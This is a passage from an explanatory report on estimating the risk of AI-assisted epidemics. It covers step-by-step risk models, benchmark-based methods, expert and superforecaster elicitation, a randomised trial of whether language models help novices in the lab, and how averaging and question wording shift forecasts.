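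The median is useful to someone who wants a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone who adds up deaths over many years, or weighs them against the cost of a safeguard, needs the mean, because rare, very large epidemics count toward the total. But the mean depends on the top of the range, where the evidence is thinnest. Righetti gave his reviewers the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. A log-normal curve fitted to the more likely outcomes has a mean of 400,000. A curve that stretches from 100,000 to 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million if the analyst rules out anything above 10 million. (The true mean of the example is about 1.05 million. Righetti gives 1.4 million, which would be correct if the middle outcome were 1 million deaths.) An estimator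 should therefore report both the median and the mean, and state any upper limit on the death toll.

### From deaths to dollars

Righetti converts deaths into money with a value of $8.75 million per death:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion

Righetti rounds this to $100 billion. The $8.75 million is a "value of a statistical life", the amount a government is willing to spend, on average, to prevent one death. He took it from US government guidance and adjusted it for inflation. He also lists lower values that suit a worldwide estimate better, because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety. At $3 million per death the total is $36 billion, and at $1.3 million, the lowest value he lists, it is $16 billion. None of these totals includes economic damage, which he puts at about another $570,000 per death.

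Using the mean has a larger effect in the other direction. At $8.75 million each, 50,000 to 70,000 extra deaths come to roughly $440 billion to $610 billion a year. The 12,000 deaths are enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm as Righetti applies it, but the estimate reaches the definition's hundreds of billions of dollars only with the mean, not the median.

Righetti also models a scenario in which AI helps at a further step and makes the resulting epidemic worse. The annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because he raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Someone who reported only the probability would miss most of the difference between the two scenarios.

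### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked each of them to spend about five hours on it, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. They gave a range for every factor, saw the product their numbers implied, and then gave an overall estimate that could differ from it. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

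| Median estimate | Baseline probability | With AI help | Baseline deaths a year | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' median estimates are close to Righetti's at baseline, but the reviewers attribute less of the risk to AI. With AI, the experts' median rises by only 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of the increase in Righetti's estimate. Part of the reason may be that Righetti assumes that AI doubles the rate at which people attempt attacks, which one reviewer called "too speculative" and two others also questioned.

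Even the agreement at baseline is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this could have anchored them to his numbers. Their answers also varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The median of 11 such answers can be close to Righetti's figure even if the reviewers disagree with one another.

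The ranges widened as the calculation went on. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the probability of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths. Multiplying uncertain numbers compounds the uncertainty, so the final figure, the one people usually quote, is also the least certain.

### From benchmark scores to risk

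Righetti's AI scenario depends on a trial with human volunteers. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply to AI models that newer ones soon replace. SaferAI, a research organisation, has proposed using benchmarks instead, which are standard sets of test tasks that are cheap to run on each new model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

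1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble the skills that each factor requires.
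5. Ask experts how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the yearly harm.

The fifth step connects test scores to risk. The researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each one, they ask the experts to assume it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate the factor for an attacker who has that model. For example, experts might put an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack at 20% with a model that solves only the easy tasks and 40% with one that solves the hard ones. The researchers could then estimate a chance of about 30% with a new model that falls halfway between, without consulting the experts again.

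Within a scenario, the chance of completing a route is the product of the chances of its steps. If attackers can try several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

If two independent routes to an attack each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. A new AI tool may therefore raise the overall probability by opening another route, even if it makes no existing step easier.

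SaferAI has tested the method most fully on cyberattacks, where it measures harm in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine scenarios, from amateur fraud to espionage by states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers used language models as simulated experts to cover all nine.

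The researchers created the simulated experts by having a language model write five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. A language model then took on each profile in turn. It worked out what an AI capable of the benchmark task could do for an attacker, proposed a range, checked the range for over- and underconfidence, and gave a final estimate with reasons. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

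The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed those of the human experts. But for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the human experts did, and their estimates of total risk were lower too. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI. Their certainty is little reason to trust them more, because all five are profiles of one language model and share the same training and probably many of the same errors. They differed most from the human experts on quantities and on the hardest tasks, where the human experts also disagreed most with each other.

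The nine risk models indicate that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They offer the numbers so that specialists can find which input they disagree about, which is hard to do when a risk is only described as "significant".

The method also depends on good benchmarks. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for attacks that rely on deceiving people, so they used tests of technical hacking as a stand-in. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. On Cybench, one of the two they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released later the same year, solved about 60%. Once AI models can solve every task, the score can't show whether a new model is better than the last one, and the researchers have to find a harder benchmark and consult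 experts again.

### How multiplied estimates go wrong

Treating linked factors as independent can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that one person in ten is skilled and determined enough to have a 50% chance at each of two steps, and that everyone else has a 1% chance at each. The average success rate is 5.9% per step, and squaring this gives a 0.35% chance of completing both. The correct figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because most of the people who complete the first step belong to the skilled tenth.

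Righetti allows for this by estimating operational success only for people who could already complete the laboratory stage, so his estimate is higher than it would be for novices in general. He warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people forget this adjustment when multiplying a long chain of probabilities and get a number that is too low. The adjustment is hard to make by intuition, and one reviewer did not know how to condition one success rate on the other because the two were "too intertwined".

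AI also changes the link, because if it helps less able people through the laboratory stage, those who reach the next step will be less exceptional than before. Righetti assumes that this roughly cancels the help AI gives with operations, and therefore leaves O unchanged.

The number of people who try may also depend on their chance of success. Righetti accounts for this by doubling the rate for two of his groups. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to work, but they leave this link out to keep the computation manageable.

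Skill and intent may also be linked, but experts disagree about the direction. Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. Four reviewers thought technical training made people less likely to turn to violence, and two thought the opposite. Righetti's assumption changes the apparent effect of AI much more than the final risk. If PhDs were only as likely to try as science graduates, the baseline in the arithmetic above would fall from 0.17% to 0.06%, and the figure with AI help from 1.4% to 1.2%. AI would then multiply the risk by about 18 instead of 8.

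Every model of this kind also leaves out routes to the same harm. Righetti says his estimate may be best read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities, because of what his model excludes. SaferAI's method could include an allowance for unknown routes, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity. They also chose scenarios that resemble past attacks, so the method may miss new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible. Omissions can also bias an estimate upwards. Righetti's estimates of the risk with AI assistance don't account for new safeguards that developers or governments might add, so they overstate the risk if those safeguards work.

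A simulation can make the result look more precise than it is. Running it 100,000 times removes nearly all the random sampling error but does not improve the analyst's input ranges. Righetti's 1.05% has a 90% interval of 0.15% to about 13%, so the estimate supports no more precision than "about 1%". Even that interval reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not about the structure of the model. SaferAI's ranges also omit the full spread of possible outcomes, because they describe only how unsure the experts are about the average. Murray and colleagues expect this to understate the risk when the harm is heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

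### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument can fail because the underlying theory is false, because the model leaves out something important, or because someone made a mistake in the calculation. They write the full probability of an event X as

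P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. A published risk estimate is usually only the first of these terms, P(X given A).

The possibility that an analysis is flawed matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in 10,000. The flawed cases contribute 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make practically no difference to the total. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the safety assessments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test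 case.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier figure of 0.006% a year, which came from extending the curve for terrorist attacks to 100,000 deaths. If there is a 20% chance that this curve is the wrong model for epidemics, and the experts' 0.3% is correct in that case, the combined estimate is 0.065%, about eleven times as high.

Righetti's estimate of 0.15% is less sensitive to model error because it is larger. If his model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1% a year, the estimate rises to about 0.24%. That increase is meaningful, but the new estimate is still well inside his credible interval.

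Nobody knows the probability of X if the argument fails, so the formula needs a guess, and a pessimist could inflate any risk by guessing high. But leaving the term out sets it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. A base rate or a separate expert forecast can supply a more defensible value. If the model is wrong, the true risk may also be lower than the estimate, but it can't be below zero, so a very small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

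A second estimate that doesn't share the first one's assumptions gives some protection against errors in them. Righetti asked reviewers for an overall judgement as well as the six factors, so a reviewer who thought the model missed something could give an overall judgement that differed from the product of the factors. He also compared his baseline with the larger expert survey's 0.3%, a figure he had not seen when he made his own estimate. The two figures are not fully independent, because he used the survey's answers to other questions to set several of his inputs.

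## Asking experts and forecasters

Many inputs to a step-by-step model lack good historical data and rest on someone's judgement. An estimator can also skip the steps and ask people directly for the annual probability of the whole event. The 0.3% baseline came from this method. Either way, the result depends on whom the estimator asks, how they ask, and how they combine the answers. The choice of average alone can change the result more than tenfold.

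### Four ways to run a panel

People who simply meet and talk tend to drift towards the most senior or most confident person in the room. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, guards against this by keeping answers anonymous:

1. An organiser sends every member of a panel the same precisely worded questions.
2. Members answer privately and give their reasons.
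3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. Members answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop moving, usually after two or three rounds.
5. The organiser reports the median and the spread.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists judging rare events. Answers also tend to converge from round to round whether or not they are becoming more accurate.

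The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions:

1. The analyst writes about ten test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For the test questions and the real ones, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration, meaning how well the stated ranges match where the true values fall, and informativeness, meaning how narrow the ranges are.
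4. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration is too poor gets a weight of zero.
5. The analyst uses the weights to combine the answers to the real questions.

Performance weighting would give almost no weight to an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on six of ten test questions, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 7,000 times. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked 33 applications by scoring experts on some of the test questions and using those scores to weight their predictions for the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier checked fewer studies and found no clear advantage. For catastrophic risk, the harder problem is writing test questions that resemble the real one. An expert who judges the length of past outbreaks well may have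 no special insight into how many people want to start one.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with open discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to set their range too close to it. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses why they differ. They often find that two people understood the question differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known later, and found that discussion improved the estimates. The nine cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's project worked in much the same way.

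Superforecaster panels grew out of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. One team, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into small groups, where they shared information and updated their forecasts often. They stayed well ahead of other participants in later years, so luck can't explain much of their success.

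Forecasters have earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a year and had answers nowhere near 0.3%. The usual score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is barely affected by errors among small probabilities. A forecaster who says 0.3% when the true probability is 1.5% does worse by 0.000144 points on average than one who says 1.5%. Saying 50% when the true probability is 60% worsens the average score by 0.01, about 70 times as much. If each event had a 1.5% probability, it would take around 200 independent questions before a record with no events became surprising, with a probability of about 5%, and no forecaster has earned a reputation on questions like these.

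### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute led *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the survey behind the 0.3% baseline. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters gave estimates for 2028. Twenty-seven of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest had experience in one. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, policy research institutes and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry about the risk more than other biologists do, although the superforecasters gave similar estimates.

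The respondents then considered thirteen AI capabilities. For each one, they assumed that a test in early 2026 had shown that AI had it, then estimated the 2028 risk again.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
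| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, which makes the estimated effect of safeguards a threefold fall. Comparing it with the 1.5% would overstate the effect as almost fourfold. The safeguards are demanding. Companies would have to keep the files of their most capable models private and protect the models against users who try to get round their refusals, and the major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That is a judgement, since nobody has tried the measures together, and a single widely available model without protections could undo much of the benefit.

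OpenAI's o3 met the virology condition in April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats. The experts judged each capability separately, and the virology result was enough by itself, so their answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028.

There is a good reason not to take these forecasts literally. Most respondents thought this capability would arrive after 2030, so they had to imagine a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected. Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect other changes they imagined in that world. Someone who learns that AI has passed the test, while little else has changed, may decide that the test was a poor sign of danger. Later forecasts fit this explanation. When the institute surveyed a different panel after o3's result, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even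 though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the panels had different members, the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the 1.5% was a poor guide to what informed people would think once the condition was met.

Members of the later panel also disagreed widely, which their median does not show. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, and the second figure is 200 times the first. Charts of the 2025 survey show a 95% confidence interval around each median, which readers can easily mistake for the spread of the experts' estimates. The interval indicates how much the median might shift with another sample of similar experts, so with enough respondents it would become very narrow, however much they disagreed.

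### The Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the later panel to predict the result of a randomised trial, so the forecasts could be checked. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was running the trial to test whether language models help novices in a laboratory.

For the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

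Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues found that this difference was far from statistically significant.

The forecasters had expected a quite different result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

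| Median prediction | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' median forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the closest to the results, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. The virologists may have done worst because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and this was only one trial. The virologists' forecasts also look better when judged on how much AI helps rather than on how many novices succeed. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double.

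A factor of 1.3 is close to the trial's best estimate. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, after seeing the results. It put the effect on the core sequence at 1.3 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.7 to 2.35, so the trial can't distinguish between no help and a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with language models did get further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

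The trial is more informative about the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about ten points in favour of the internet group to seven points in favour of the language-model group. A ten-point gain from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, at least for novices given eight weeks and an equipped laboratory. Righetti co-authored both the trial and the 2025 survey, so the trial, the survey and the scenario are not fully independent.

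### From laboratory results to outbreak risk

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, then forecast again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

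This is a small change for people who had overestimated the success rate with AI fivefold, but a larger one would have been hard to justify. The forecast covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices has little bearing on either. In Righetti's model, if AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.3 for everyone without a biology PhD and changes nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 0.19%. If the multiplier is 2.35, the top of the trial's interval, the probability rises to 0.25%. A novice trial would have to find a much larger effect to change the total substantially.

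The forecasters thought a larger effect would raise the risk. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, against 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of language-model users to succeed and still put the risk at 0.3%. The forecasters may have seen a jump from 5% to 25% in one year as an alarming sign of rapid progress. They may also have had no settled view of how laboratory success translates into risk, and given a higher number because the question suggested a more dangerous world.

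Their forecasts also moved much closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But as in any Delphi panel, the forecasters had learned each other's answers as well as the facts, and either could have made their forecasts converge.

All of this concerns language models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year out of date. How much that matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practical skill that written advice can't supply, newer models might help little more than the old ones did. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was another cause. They also tested models from 2026, which gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial weaker evidence about current AI, though correct advice may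 still not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with language models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that their earlier predictions were much too high, so they may have overcorrected.

Newer trials haven't settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer in November 2026, describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, but the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two AI models is also meant to show what releasing one more model would add, which is a narrower question than how much AI helps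 in total. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five forecasters put the annual risk of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, the mean is 1.26%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 0.11%. If such an epidemic would kill a million people on average, the expected number of deaths a year is 3,000 using the median, 12,600 using the mean and 1,100 using the geometric mean.

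Each method is sensitive to different people, as changing one forecast at a time shows.

| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.26% | 0.11% |
| Highest rises from 5% to 10% | 0.3% | 2.26% | 0.12% |
| Lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.0001% | 0.3% | 1.26% | 0.07% |
| Middle falls from 0.3% to 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.22% | 0.09% |

The mean can depend heavily on the most worried forecaster. In a panel of 77, one person who answers 20% adds 0.26 percentage points to the mean, nearly as much as the institute's median. That person might know something the others don't, or might have misread the question. The geometric mean gives very low answers much more influence than the ordinary mean does, and a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the others answer. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects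 it from mistakes in those answers but also discards any information they contain.

Whether to combine the five forecasts with the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the correct view and nobody can tell which, the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to the chance that an argument is wrong. If instead all five forecasts are noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the better estimate. Forecasting tournaments give some support to a similar method, the geometric mean of the odds, which has tended to beat the arithmetic mean. But those tournaments had few questions about very rare events, where the two methods differ most.

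The mean is the better average for estimating expected deaths, as it was for the results of Righetti's simulation. An estimator who uses it should first ask the people with the highest answers for their reasons, then publish the median and quartiles beside it. Anyone comparing two panels also has to check that both results use the same kind of average, since an apparent rise from 0.3% to 1.26% could come from using a different average, without any change of opinion.

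Forecasting teams often push a group's average forecast further from 50%, on the grounds that each member has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. This adjustment works well elsewhere but is risky for small probabilities. A common method is to raise the odds to a power above one. A power of 1.5 moves a combined forecast of 70% only to 78%, but it cuts a forecast of 0.3% to 0.017%, an eighteenfold reduction without any new evidence.

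### Whom to trust

Experts on weapons have been too pessimistic before. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) collected the views of 85 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, 33% for a major biological terrorist attack, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reported that none of these happened and judged the experts' predictive ability poor.

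This failure is smaller than it sounds. The four averages add up to about 1.3 expected attacks in ten years, and none occurred. If the four risks were independent, the chance of seeing none was about 20%, so the first decade alone doesn't show that the group was badly wrong. Twenty years without an attack is stronger evidence, because the chance of that would have been only 4% if the same rates had continued, although nobody asked the experts about the second decade. Some individuals were clearly wrong, including four who had said a nuclear attack within ten years was certain.

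The way Senator Richard Lugar ran the survey helps explain the high numbers. He chose people whose opinions he valued, as part of a campaign for more spending on weapons control. Of those who responded, 79% thought their own country spent too little on it, and none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues also found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%, which suggests that many people said "50%" when they had no idea. The survey did not ask for ranges or reasons, so there is no way to check this.

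The survey's most quoted figure, a 50% chance of some attack within five years, was Lugar's own summary rather than an answer to any question, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce it from the responses. It may have come from combining the four medians as though the risks were independent, which gives 48%, although Lugar warned against that calculation. He also wrote that the survey was not a scientific poll. But of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found citing the survey, 105 used its results, mostly without criticizing the method.

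On AI, the errors have gone the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on existential risks, and in 2025 it checked the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

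| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. They tend to start from base rates and expect little change, which works well on most questions but poorly when a technology is improving unusually fast. The four outcomes shouldn't count as separate failures, because a single mistake about the pace of AI progress would produce all of them.

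Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions of that year's benchmark scores were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, the hacking benchmark that SaferAI used, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks, though too low on companies' revenue. Forecasts of AI capability seem reasonably reliable one year ahead and much less reliable three years ahead. The assumptions about AI in a 2025 estimate for 2028 therefore need rechecking, even if the assumptions about terrorists still hold.

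Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would have been more accurate than Lugar's experts, but it would be useless for planning against a catastrophe. Taking the group's median improved accuracy considerably, so the evidence for using a panel is stronger than the evidence for any particular choice of who should be on it.

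These checks of short-term accuracy have not yet shown whose long-term warnings to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop for researchers in the field, describes a related problem with using language models in place of experts. The models' answers can't be tested against an agreed human answer, because groups of human experts disagree with each other.

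An estimator can still divide the work by what each group has shown it can do. Biologists and security specialists are needed to define the steps of an attack and explain why one might fail, even though the virologists in the Active Site survey were poor judges of how many novices would succeed. Superforecasters have a better record of turning such explanations into probabilities, except when the answer depends on how fast AI improves. On those questions, a current test result is more informative than either group's forecast from a few years ago. Publishing the groups' medians separately lets readers see whether a combined figure such as 0.3% reflects agreement or is only the midpoint between two groups that disagree.

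## How the form of the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can change the answer far more than the choice of panel. In 2022, a group of college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When researchers asked them again in a different form, their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a world of eight billion people, the first estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

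### The 2022 tournament and its public survey

The graduates took part in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with cash prizes for the most useful explanations. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds. The superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%.

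For the public survey, the institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were from the UK or the US.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

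In a follow-up, the institute showed members of the same group ten events with known probabilities. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

The institute had changed both the format of the question and the list of examples. The format could matter because someone who thinks an event almost impossible may write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, but can easily write a very large X. The examples may have acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to four groups, covering each format with and without examples.

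In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described some further testing of the examples. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. The examples therefore influence at least some answers, but this test can't show how much of the fall came from the format.

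The answer of 1 in 30 million is not necessarily closer to the public's real belief than 2%, because people who pick the lowest number on offer may only mean "very unlikely", as may people who write 2%. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans gave a median 5% chance of human extinction this century, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the very highest priority. They might well have set a lower threshold if they had understood 5% as a 1 in 20 chance of eight billion deaths.

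Public answers also vary between surveys that all use percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that an earlier sample of Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI alone, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times what Coleman and colleagues' respondents gave for extinction from any cause.

No one knows whether experts would shift as much as the public. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. Superforecasters may be less susceptible, since they work with probabilities regularly and are willing to write very small percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. But even an effect thousands of times weaker than the one in the public survey would matter. If the second method lowered the AI experts'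 3% estimate only a hundredfold, it would fall to 0.03%.

The tournament also shows that people can answer differently about a whole risk and about its parts. Williams, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the results on biological risk, reports that seven specialists gave a median 1% chance of extinction from disease by 2100, against 0.012% among the superforecasters. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The specialists may have had other routes in mind, or one or both groups may never have connected their overall figure with their figures for the separate routes.

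### Even shares and "50%"

People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given, so their answers depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about the local climate has to divide 100% among "below 10°C", "10 to 20°C" and "above 20°C". An even split puts 33% on temperatures above 20°C. If the researcher divides the top category into "20 to 25°C", "25 to 30°C" and "above 30°C", an even split puts 60% on the same temperatures.

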